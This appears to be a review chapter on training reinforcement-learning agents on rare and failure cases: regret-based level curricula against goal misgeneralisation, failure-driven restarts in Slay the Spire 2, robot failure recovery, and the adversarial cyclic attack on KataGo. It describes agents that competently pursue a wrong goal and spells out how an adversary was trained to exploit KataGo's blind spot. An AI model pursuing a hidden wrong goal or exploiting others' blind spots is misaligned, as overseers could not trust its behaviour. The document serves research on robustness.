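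### Why average return tolerates the wrong goal

Distinguishing levels, like ice on the grid track, are rare, so they barely affect the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this in two theorems.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share when the policy is in use. In each distinguishing level, a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can lose more than some amount C. Let ε be the optimisation error, so that training may stop at any policy that scores within ε of the best.

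The first theorem covers training for average return. If α ≤ ε, some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere comes within ε of the best average return in training but falls short by more than βC in use. On ordinary levels this policy loses nothing, because the best way to pursue the wrong goal is also a best way to pursue the right one. On distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the permitted error.

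The second theorem covers *minimax regret*. Here an adversary chooses the levels on which the policy has the most regret, and training tries to make that worst case as small as possible:

min_π max_θ Regret(π, θ)

where θ stands for a level. Any policy within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on every mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets in use. The proof depends on the policy being able to see the whole level. One policy can then be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture.

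For example, let one training maze in 500 be distinguishing (α = 0.002), let 90% of the mazes in use be distinguishing (β = 0.9), and let ε be 0.01. Ignoring discounting, and assuming that the corner-seeking mouse never reaches the cheese by accident, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule the mouse has learned | Average return in training | Average return in use | Highest regret in any maze |
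|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.998 | 0.1 | 1 |

Training for average return can stop at either rule, because their average returns differ by only 0.002. Training for minimax regret excludes the corner rule, because its highest regret is 100 times the permitted error.

The comparison somewhat favors minimax regret, because the second theorem assumes that training gets within 0.01 of the best return in every maze. That is much harder than getting within 0.01 on average. If the adversary is imperfect and its levels give a regret within δ of the worst case, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. An adversary that never finds the distinguishing levels has a large δ, so most of the practical difficulty is in finding them.

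The first theorem shows that a policy with the wrong goal can pass, but not that training will produce one. The goal a policy learns also depends on what is easy for the network to learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict which goal a policy will learn, testing agents from over 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each.

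An adversary that looks for low return instead of high regret would not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes.

### Building a buffer of levels

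The practical methods find high-regret levels by generating many levels and keeping the worst. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the basic method, PLR, to speed up learning in games with randomly generated levels. Each episode has four steps:

1. Choose at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one.
2. Run the current policy on the level and train on the result.
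3. Score the level by the average size of the value network's prediction errors during the run.
4. Update the odds that each old level will come up for replay.

The odds combine a level's score with its *staleness*, the number of episodes since the policy last played it:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i)

P_stale is proportional to staleness. P_score is proportional to (1/rankᵢ)^(1/τ), where the level with the highest score has rank 1 and the temperature τ controls how concentrated P_score is on the top-ranked levels.

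Suppose the levels ranked first, second and third by score were last played 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago. With ρ = 0.1 and τ = 1, their chances of replay are 50%, 27% and 23%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set τ to 0.1, which gives the first level 1,024 times the score-based weight of the second. The chances become 91%, 2% and 7%, and nearly all of the third level's chance comes from staleness.

The staleness term also gives some protection against forgetting. As in prioritised replay of single transitions, a low score can be out of date, but the staleness term eventually causes the level to be replayed and rescored. With 200 training levels per game, PLR significantly improved results on unseen levels in 10 of 16 games.

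*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) turned PLR into a method for minimax regret, known as robust PLR. It replaced the prediction-error score with an estimate of regret. It also changed training so that the policy plays a new level only to let the algorithm score it, and trains only on levels from the buffer.

Discarding all that training data seems wasteful, but the random levels pull the policy away from the minimax solution. Suppose that a share p of training comes from replayed levels and the rest from random ones, and that training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the adversary can do better by changing alone. The policy's worst-case regret can then exceed the minimum by up to

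2 · (1 − p) · (highest return − lowest return)

With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this allowance is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels sets p to 1 and removes the allowance.

Robust PLR keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret in a fixed-size buffer. Once the policy masters a level, its regret falls, and a level with higher regret can replace it. This is sensible for finding new weaknesses, but it makes the buffer a poor record of past ones. If the policy later forgets how to solve a level that has left the buffer, the algorithm can detect the loss only when the generator produces a similar level, which could take a long time if such levels are rare.

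### Editing the stored levels

Random generation is also a slow way to find the next hard level. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) added an editing step to robust PLR. After the policy trains on a stored level, their algorithm, ACCEL, makes a few small changes to the level, such as adding or removing walls. The policy then plays the edited level without training on it, and ACCEL adds the level to the buffer only if its estimated regret is high enough. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built mazes with more walls and longer solutions than the other methods did. Its agents solved nearly all of a set of human-designed mazes, while agents trained with robust PLR solved under 80%.

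ACCEL assumes that regret changes smoothly, so a level close to a high-regret level probably has high regret too. For the corner-seeking mouse, this holds when an edit moves a wall in a maze where the cheese is already away from the corner. It fails when an edit moves the cheese out of the corner, because that one change can raise regret from 0 to nearly 1. Editing is therefore a good way to make more distinguishing levels, but the buffer needs to contain one first.

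### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared robust PLR and ACCEL with *domain randomisation*, the standard practice of training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They used three maze tasks on a 13 × 13 grid:

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, ordinary levels have the cheese in the top-left corner, and distinguishing levels have it anywhere.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, ordinary levels have cheese and a dish in the same place, and distinguishing levels separate them. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either one, but only cheese earns a reward.
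- In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse uses up a key to open each chest and earns a reward only for chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key early is usually reasonable. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. After training, the researchers tested every policy on the distinguishing levels.

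To learn the intended goal, policies trained with domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, the policies still did well on ordinary levels but competently pursued the wrong goal on distinguishing ones, so the cause was not a lack of skill. They had also seen many examples. A run in Cheese in the Corner covered about 1.6 million mazes, so even at 1% the mouse had trained on roughly 16,000 with the cheese away from the corner.

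At the same 1% share, all of the regret-based methods learned to go to the cheese in Cheese in the Corner, and some still did at much lower shares. They learned this because their buffers concentrated the distinguishing levels, which in nearly every setting made up a larger share of the levels chosen for training than of those the generator produced. The policies still performed well on ordinary levels despite the extra practice on rare ones.

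The two regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because they also ran the policy on levels they didn't train it on. Domain randomisation could use that extra time for longer training, which the researchers tested in Cheese on a Dish. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, it did not match the performance that most regret-based methods reached in 200 million steps, even after 1.5 billion.

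Each regret-based method also fails when distinguishing levels become rare enough, because a buffer can only keep levels that the generator has produced. The second theorem doesn't predict this limit. The most robust combination was ACCEL with exact regret values, which worked in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. At a share of 1 in 100,000, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing mazes in a whole run of the corner task, but ACCEL multiplied them by editing.

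In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits to move the cheese freely, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the generator never produced a distinguishing level. That success depended on the researchers thinking to make the cheese's position editable. In another variant, every edited level had the same chance of being distinguishing as a newly generated one. This variant did worse than the main version, which supports the view that editing is useful because it copies rare levels.

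To test robustness more closely, the researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one maze. Policies trained with the better methods collected the cheese from more of the positions, but some of these policies still failed at certain positions. The researchers did not measure whether policies could still solve distinguishing levels that they had once solved.

### When the best past return is too low

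The regret scores came from two sources. One was an exact solver, which worked out the best possible return for each level. In the cheese tasks it only had to find the shortest path. In Keys and Chests it compared 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests. The other was an estimate that needs no solver:

estimated regret = highest return ever achieved on the level − current average return

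This estimate is similar to the one in RARE, but it applies to whole levels. Both are too low where no earlier version of the policy did well.

This weakness made the method fail in Keys and Chests. Suppose a mouse that hoards keys opens 1.5 chests on average in a maze with ten keys and three chests, and has never opened more than two there. The true regret is about 1.5, but the estimate is only 0.5. In an ordinary maze the same mouse averages 2.2 chests and once opened three, so the estimate is 0.8. The buffer will then prioritize the ordinary maze, where there is less to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the problem to the distinguishing levels having far fewer chests, which makes a high return by luck unlikely.

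With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than both domain randomisation and robust PLR in Keys and Chests. Editing seems to have made the error more harmful, because ACCEL also fills the buffer with variations on the levels that the estimate wrongly favours. ACCEL performed well on the same task with the exact solver, so the regret estimate caused the poor results.

Other estimates of regret also have problems. PAIRED, an earlier method, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' returns, which can be inaccurate if the second agent is also weak. FARR trains a new policy to solve each level it scores, which So and colleagues think takes too much computation for tasks that are slow to learn. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge for the whole approach, since it can also favour levels where the agent does badly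 only by chance.

The most common score for robust PLR and ACCEL is *positive value loss*, which averages the amounts by which a run goes better than the value network predicted and counts shortfalls as zero. This seems badly suited to goal misgeneralization, because if the network predicts a reward at the corner and the mouse finds nothing there, the shortfall adds nothing to the score. Langosco and colleagues found that the value network in CoinRun did learn to rely on location.

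In 2026, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues proposed a score that does count disappointments, in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. *Maximised negative advantage* uses the most promising point in a run as evidence of what was possible. In a level without randomness, and with accurate values,

Regret ≥ max_t [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ)] − V(s₀)

Suppose a mouse's value at the start is 0.3, but one run takes it to a place where its value is 0.9. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always took that route would get an average return of 0.9, so the regret at the start is at least 0.6. This holds even if the mouse doesn't reach the cheese in that run. In practice, the level's score averages similar gaps over the whole run. The score is zero if the policy has never solved the level, because an inaccurate value network could otherwise give impossible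 levels a high score.

Mead and colleagues tested the new score in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch a key first. Few random mazes require the key, much as few training mazes distinguish the mouse's two goals. When Robust PLR scored mazes by positive value loss or the best past return, it did extremely poorly on held-out mazes that required the key. With the new score, it beat all the earlier methods in the comparison. But when the mazes grew from 13 × 13 to 21 × 21, methods that search for mazes at random or by editing did much worse than a trained generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it. Training with that generator took about four times as long. Mead and colleagues did not test whether the new score prevents goal misgeneralization.

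Some researchers no longer estimate regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) ranks levels by *learnability*, which is p(1 − p) for a policy that succeeds with probability p. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, for levels that the policy solves half the time. For a corner-seeking mouse that happens to reach the cheese in 5% of runs, learnability is 0.0475, about a fifth of the maximum, while regret is 0.95. If the mouse never reaches the cheese, learnability is zero. Ranking by learnability may therefore miss the levels that would correct a wrong goal, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had yet studied this.

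### Regret that training cannot reduce

Better regret estimates can make a different problem worse, which is that training can't remove some regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent in a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so the best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains.

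If we add ordinary mazes where the goal is worth 0.9, an agent that can't solve them has a regret of at most 0.9. This is below the regret of 1 on T-mazes, so an adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing T-mazes. Learning stalls, although the agent could still improve a great deal on the ordinary mazes. The agent already meets the minimax standard because its worst-case regret is as low as it can be.

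This also weakens the second theorem. The mouse could see its whole maze, so its lowest possible worst-case regret was zero. For agents with a limited view, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to add a term to the regret bound: the gap between the regret that remains in the worst mixture of levels and the regret that remains when the agent is in use. If T-mazes were among the possible levels, that gap could be as large as 1, and the guarantee would hold even for a mouse that ignored the cheese altogether.

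Beukman and colleagues respond with *ReMiDi*, which fills a series of buffers:

1. Run robust PLR with the first buffer for a fixed time.
2. Start a new buffer, and reject any level that looks the same to the agent as one in an earlier buffer.
3. Train on the new levels, but only on the parts of each run that the agent can tell apart from the earlier levels.
4. Repeat, typically about four times in all.

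The T-mazes fill the first buffer, so the second has to be filled with other levels. In theory, each round leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels.

Even with exact regret values, robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly in ordinary mazes, while ReMiDi went on to train on other mazes and did better. The difference was clearer in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent could see the answer, and in others it had to guess for ten times the reward. Robust PLR trained its agent on guessing, and the agent failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's agent guessed equally well and always chose correctly when it could see the answer. Another experiment mixed a simulated walking task with levels that required an unguessable action. The four-legged robot scored 257 at walking with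 ReMiDi and −50 with robust PLR.

ReMiDi keeps its old buffers to identify levels it should avoid, but never trains on those buffers again. The theory assumes that behaviour in the old levels stays fixed, but the experiments used a single network for every round, so later updates could damage earlier skills. Beukman and colleagues suggest, as future work, returning to the old buffers from time to time. The method also has to determine whether the agent could have seen the same thing in an earlier level. They could calculate this exactly in these tasks, but that may not be possible in larger ones. They designed the tasks to cause stalling, and acknowledge that stalling had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks.

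Hidden information creates a second difficulty, even where learning continues. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that can't see ice in advance. A buffer of high-regret levels will contain far more icy roads than the car will meet in use, so the car may learn to drive slowly everywhere. The paper's method still chooses icy levels, but at each step it trains on a simulated outcome drawn from the true odds of ice, given what the car has observed so far. This requires knowing those odds and being able to reset the simulator to any state.

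### A correct reward in rare levels

Regret-based training can work without anyone identifying the wrong goal in advance, because a policy that earns too little reward in some level has regret there, whatever goal it pursues. But regret depends on the reward function, and both theorems assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels.

Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. A corner-seeking mouse has no regret in those mazes, so the algorithm does not keep them. A mouse that goes to the cheese has high regret there, so the buffer fills with those mazes and training teaches the mouse to go to the corner. Such errors are most likely in situations that designers rarely see, and this method is designed to find those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in unusual cases, and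 suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain there and encourage cautious behaviour.

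## Restarting training where runs are lost, in a card game and in robotics

Replaying a stored level from the beginning works well for a maze of a few dozen steps, but in a long game the policy may make hundreds of decisions before reaching the point where it usually loses. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) restart training partway through the game, at points they choose by counting where complete runs end.

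In *Slay the Spire 2*, the player fights through three acts of randomly generated encounters while building a deck of cards. Each act ends with a boss, and a single defeat ends the run. The game has five playable characters, including the Ironclad, the Regent and the Silent, and eleven difficulty levels. At the highest level, a second final boss follows the first, and a winning run takes about 750 decisions.

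The policy gets little practice at the fights where most runs are lost. In an early measurement at the lowest difficulty, the last boss accounted for 7% of an Ironclad policy's decisions and 59% of its losses. The policy is a neural network that picks each action in one pass, without searching through possible future moves, so its skill in the last fight has to come entirely from training.

### Storing a run as a seed and a list of actions

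Chen and Xie run the game's own code without its graphics. A ten-character *seed* determines all of the game's random events, so the same seed and choices always produce the same run. Training uses several hundred simulator processes, called workers. To store a state, a worker saves only the seed, the character, the difficulty and the actions taken so far. To restore it, the worker repeats those actions from the start of the run, and the current policy then chooses the actions that follow.

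Replaying a run's decisions from its seed makes restarts possible in a game that can't load an arbitrary state, provided that nothing outside the seed is random. This takes extra simulator time, because a restart at the last boss means replaying the whole run up to that point. The replayed decisions don't count as training data.

Replay has to be exact, since one different card draw could make the remaining stored actions lead to a different state. Each worker therefore saves a fingerprint of the policy's observation in the stored state and checks it against the observation after the replay. In Chen and Xie's final calibration run, all 3,765 restarts matched. The fingerprint doesn't cover hidden information, such as the order of the undrawn cards, so a difference there would show up only later in the run.

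### Choosing where to restart

The workers sort stored states into twelve situations. Each act has four, which are the start of the act and the first decision of a fight against an ordinary enemy, a stronger "elite" enemy or a boss. A worker adds a state whenever a run from an ordinary start enters one of these situations, whether or not the run ends in defeat. It keeps the 16 most recent states for each situation.

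A separate *failure map* records where runs end. Every ten training updates, the algorithm adds up the latest losses in runs from ordinary starts. A loss in a fight adds 0.65 to that type of fight and 0.35 to the start of the act, because the player may have lost through poor deck-building earlier in the act. A loss outside a fight counts entirely towards the start of the act. Older losses lose half their weight at each update. The probability of choosing situation s for a restart is then

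p(s) = (s's share of the losses + 0.02) / 1.24

Adding 0.02 gives every situation some practice, and dividing by 1.24 makes the twelve probabilities add up to 1. If the last boss causes 59% of losses, as in the early measurement, its fight gets (0.65 × 0.59 + 0.02) / 1.24 ≈ 33% of restarts. The start of the third act gets at least 18%.

Half of all episodes are restarts and half begin from ordinary starts. Once a worker has chosen a situation, it picks one of its stored states with a probability proportional to

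w = 0.1 + 4q(1 − q), where q = (losses + 1) / (restarts + 2)

Here q estimates the chance of losing from that state. If the policy has lost 4 of 8 restarts from a state, q is 5/10 and the weight is 0.1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.1. If it has lost all 8, q is 9/10 and the weight is 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.46. Training therefore restarts from the first state 2.4 times as often as from the second.

Much like the learnability score for levels, this weight favours states with an uncertain outcome, and it has the same drawback. A state from which the policy has won all 8 restarts also gets 0.46, so a difficult but winnable state gets no more practice than one the policy has mastered. No oracle checks whether the policy could have won from a stored state.

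The method also keeps individual states only briefly. Once a state has caused trouble, it stays only until 16 newer ones replace it. The failure map still gives some protection against forgetting, because it soon directs more practice to any situation where the policy starts losing again.

### When loss counts point to the wrong stage

Chen and Xie give an example in which the failure map directs more practice to the stage where it is less useful. Suppose a run has two stages, and the policy passes the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. It wins 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of runs. It loses 40% of runs in the first stage and 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% in the second, so the first stage gets more of the practice.

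Now suppose that practice can raise the success rate of either stage by 0.1:

- Improving the first stage gives a win rate of 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.
- Improving the second stage gives a win rate of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

The second stage is the better choice. Fewer runs are lost there only because many never reach it. Dividing each stage's losses by its visits would rank the two correctly here (40% against 50%), but the failure map doesn't do this. Even that correction would assume that the same amount of practice helps equally in both stages.

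The pattern is similar in the actual game. Over 400 games at the highest difficulty, an Ironclad policy reached the first of the two final bosses in 63% of runs, beat it in 64% of those, and beat the second in 32% of the runs that got that far. More runs ended before the final bosses (37%) than at the second one (27%). Yet a five-point improvement against the second boss would raise the overall win rate by about two points, while the same improvement in reaching or beating the first boss would raise it by only one.

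Practice aimed at the second boss still did not help. Chen and Xie restarted training from second-boss fights, repeated each fight four times and added a reward for its outcome. In 1,024 test games, the Ironclad won 141, compared with 138 after the same amount of their usual training. The Regent won 102, compared with 138. Because they also changed the reward, the restarts may not have caused the Regent's worse result.

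Many of these fights were probably lost before they began. Chen and Xie took 125 defeats at the final bosses and replayed the third act of each run 12 times, making every decision afresh. For 90 of the defeats (72%), none of the replays ended in a win. This suggests that the deck was already too weak by the end of the second act, though twelve failures don't prove that a win was impossible. Restarting at the boss would then be too late, like starting the car on ice one cell before the barrier. The failure map can't correct this because it assigns each loss only to the act in which it happened.

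### A controlled study with 18 training runs

To test whether the failure map helps, Chen and Xie compared three ways of starting episodes: ordinary starts only, restarts spread equally over the twelve situations, and restarts guided by the failure map. They trained a Regent and a Silent policy at the lowest difficulty, with three random initialisations of the network for each character. Each run trained on about 50 million decisions, and each final policy played the same 1,024 new games.

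| Character and initialisation | Wins, ordinary starts only | Wins, equal restarts | Wins, failure map | Failure map minus equal restarts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regent 1 | 74 | 54 | 99 | +4.4 |
| Regent 2 | 60 | 54 | 94 | +3.9 |
| Regent 3 | 80 | 106 | 131 | +2.4 |
| Silent 1 | 114 | 72 | 86 | +1.4 |
| Silent 2 | 28 | 53 | 40 | −1.3 |
| Silent 3 | 29 | 35 | 46 | +1.1 |

The failure map raised the Regent's average win rate to 10.6%, compared with 7.0% for each of the other two methods. Restarting alone did not improve the average, so the 3.6-point gain came from choosing which situations to restart from. The map had no consistent effect for the Silent. The average difference was 0.4 points, far smaller than the variation between initialisations, which ranged from 28 to 114 wins with ordinary starts.

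With only three initialisations, the failure map would come out ahead in all three Regent comparisons one time in eight even if it made no difference. An earlier pilot, which briefly continued training a single Regent policy, gave differences of +6.0, −3.5 and +4.0 points.

Extra simulation doesn't explain why the failure map did better than equal restarts. Replaying stored actions increased the number of simulated decisions by about 45% with the failure map and 50% with equal restarts. The comparison with ordinary starts is less fair, because those runs needed no replay.

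Compared with equal restarts, the map moved practice towards the starts of acts and the first two bosses, and away from ordinary and elite fights in the third act. The last boss got 8.5% of the Regent's restarts instead of 7.2%, and 5.9% of the Silent's instead of 6.4%. These policies were still weak, so most of their runs presumably ended before the last boss.

The weights within each situation probably mattered little in this study. Each worker made only about 380 restarts per run, spread over twelve situations, and new states kept replacing old ones, so most stored states had probably been tried once or not at all. An untried state has a weight of 1.1, and one restart lowers it only to 0.99, whether the policy wins or loses.

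### Higher win rates after much longer training

Chen and Xie's released policies are far stronger, but the controlled study doesn't explain why. Averaged over the five characters, the released policies won 80.2% of games at the lowest difficulty and 8.05% at the highest. They had trained on more than 20 times as many decisions as the policies in the study. Chen and Xie also changed the difficulty, the learning rate and whether the characters shared a network during training, without testing each change separately.

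In the final, better-controlled stage of training, the Ironclad, the Silent and a third character, the Defect, trained for another 118 million decisions at the highest difficulty, with the failure map in use throughout. Over 2,560 new games per character, the Ironclad's win rate rose from 12.4% to 15.6% and the Defect's from 3.0% to 8.1%. The Silent's rise, from 1.8% to 2.4%, may be due to chance. Because each policy was compared with its earlier version, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the failure map and how much from longer practice at the highest difficulty.

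The policies may also have forgotten some of what they had learned. After the extra training, the Ironclad won 460 of 512 games at the lowest difficulty, down from 479. After a separate long training run at the highest difficulty, another character, the Necrobinder, won 345 games at the lowest difficulty, down from 372. Both declines are small enough that chance may have contributed, but forgetting is plausible because neither policy was still training on easy games. Chen and Xie did not test whether their policies could still win from particular states where they had previously succeeded.

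### Working back from the goal

An older method chooses restart states by how often the policy succeeds from each one, without counting where complete runs fail. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robot arms to slide a ring onto a peg and to turn a key in a lock. The arm earned a reward only for completing the task. An untrained arm never succeeds from most starting positions, so it gets no reward to learn from.

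Their method begins with one state in which the task is already complete, and works outwards:

1. Take up to 50 random actions from the current starts, and choose 200 of the states reached as new starts.
2. Add 100 starts from a store of earlier useful ones.
3. Train the policy from all 300.
4. Keep the starts from which it succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and return to step 1.

As the policy masters the starts nearest the goal, they drop out of the list, and the random actions reach states further away. The store in step 2, which supplies a third of the starts in every round, is meant to prevent forgetting. Florensa and colleagues rely on earlier work as evidence that it does, and did not test the method without the store.

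Ordinary training succeeded in about 10% of attempts with the ring and 2% with the key, almost always from positions where the task was nearly finished. Policies trained with the reverse method succeeded from a wide range of distant positions. They learned more slowly without the 10–90% rule, so part of the benefit came from choosing starts of suitable difficulty.

This approach wouldn't transfer easily to *Slay the Spire 2*. It assumes that random actions can lead from the goal back to the ordinary starts, but nobody can play a card game backwards from a win. A state closer to the end of a run also isn't easier if the deck is too weak. Chen and Xie therefore take their states from the policy's own runs. They did not compare their method with this approach, with Go-Explore's preference for rarely visited states, or with Prioritized Level Replay.

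### Robots that learn from their failures

Restoring failure states is also useful in robotics, but the robot policies in the next four projects learn mainly by imitation, copying recorded actions instead of learning from rewards. The results therefore show how training on failures affects these policies, but not how it would affect policies trained with reinforcement learning.

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, use reinforcement learning only to search for failures. Their adversary earns rewards for finding changes to the scene, such as a different table colour or dimmer light, that make a robot arm fail. It predicts each outcome from the most similar labelled example instead of running the robot. The team then used imitation learning to fine-tune a lifting policy on the failures that the adversary ranked highest. The policy's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%, compared with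 85.5% for a set of failures with seven times as much data. The paper describes this larger set both as all known failures and as randomly selected ones, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how such training affects ordinary performance. They collected 629 failures of a single simulated robot policy and saved the exact simulator states. For the failures used in training, a person took over near the point where the run went wrong and finished the task. Copies of the policy then trained on these recoveries, on the original demonstrations, or on an equal mix of the two, each for the same number of updates.

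| Training data | Recovery from new failures | Success from ordinary starts | Success from ordinary starts, stricter time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Human recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Equal mix | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |

Training on recoveries more than doubled the recovery rate but lowered the policy's success rate from ordinary starts by 30 points. Mixing in old demonstrations roughly halved that loss, though it made little difference under the stricter time limit. Forgetting explains only part of the loss, because the policy had also learned from the human recoveries to move more slowly. Li and colleagues also tried offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data, on both recoveries and failed runs. The resulting policy recovered in 53.5% of cases, too small a gain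 over imitation to rule out chance.

In *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorts a policy's failures into types, then writes one program to detect each type and another to recover from it. The simulator restores each failure many times, shifts the robot or the objects slightly each time, and runs the recovery program. The policy learns to imitate the successful recoveries, which are mixed 1:1 with its original demonstrations to limit forgetting. After two rounds, success on 50 tasks for two-armed robots rose from 79% to 93%. Li and colleagues used the same ratio and their policy still lost ordinary performance, so the ratio alone can't explain this result.

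The detectors were out of date after one round of training. They had correctly classified at least 94% of the original policy's failed runs, but only 54% to 72% of the new policy's, until the language model revised them. Uesato and colleagues had anticipated this problem for predictors trained on old failures.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, added the failed runs themselves to the imitation data. They labelled every run as a success or a failure, and asked the policies for a success at test time. With the amount of training held fixed, this made two robot policies worse. Given three attempts at each of 31 new test cases, one policy solved 2, compared with 7 when it had trained on successes alone, and the other solved 1 instead of 6. Xie and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but the failed runs took the place of successful ones in training. Reinforcement learning makes the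 actions in a failed run less likely because the return is low, whereas imitation makes the actions it copies more likely, and only a text label distinguished the failed runs here.

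## Go positions stored against a known attack

In *Slay the Spire 2*, the policy's own runs showed where it was losing. Failures are harder to find this way in KataGo, a Go program, because it learns by playing against itself, and two copies with the same blind spot rarely exploit it. In 2022, outside researchers found a serious weakness by training an opponent to beat KataGo. KataGo's developer responded by starting some training games from stored examples of the attack. Later tests measured how well this worked against both the stored attacks and new ones.

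### The cyclic weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, using the network to evaluate them. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches. With only 64 visits per move, the December 2023 network had a higher estimated rating than any human player in history.

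In a *cyclic attack*, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the ring. An amateur could prevent this by capturing the small group first, so these positions are true failure states.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, thinks the network miscounts the ring's liberties. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which information moves mainly from each point to its neighbours. Such a network can count a long group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. In a ring, the totals can keep going round and include the same liberties again, so a ring with four liberties might look as if it had eight. In many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, the error disappeared when the ring was broken, even if the inner group was still surrounded.

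Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. A counting method that fails on rings therefore works in nearly every game, so ordinary training does little to correct it.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found the weakness by training a second network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so an attacker has to be able to run the network but doesn't need to see its weights.

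Before training, the adversary would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it began training against older versions that used little or no search. It moved on to a stronger opponent whenever it was winning often enough.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule against passing while a pass could still affect the result, then repeated the training. The second adversary discovered the cyclic attack. It won 97% of games against KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 at 4,096 visits, and 72% at 10 million visits. Its training took about 10% as much computation as KataGo's.

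The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. Human experts have copied its strategy and used it to beat KataGo and other leading programs. Wu tested three other programs by hand and found that they all badly misjudged cyclic positions, so the weakness is not specific to KataGo.

### Starting one game in 1,250 from a stored position

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo's developer began the repair in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games, or one in 1,250, from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. As Go players found other versions of the ring, the developer added positions from those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By comparison, Chen and Xie restarted half of all episodes from stored states.

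The current network plays both sides from a stored position. If the ring is captured, the result corrects the network's estimate of who was winning, and the network also learns from the moves the search preferred. The adversary takes no part in this training. About two months after the repair began, Wu reported that the network's judgement of many cyclic positions had changed dramatically and was still improving.

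By December 2023, the original adversary no longer won any games. But new adversaries did:

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (before the repair) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
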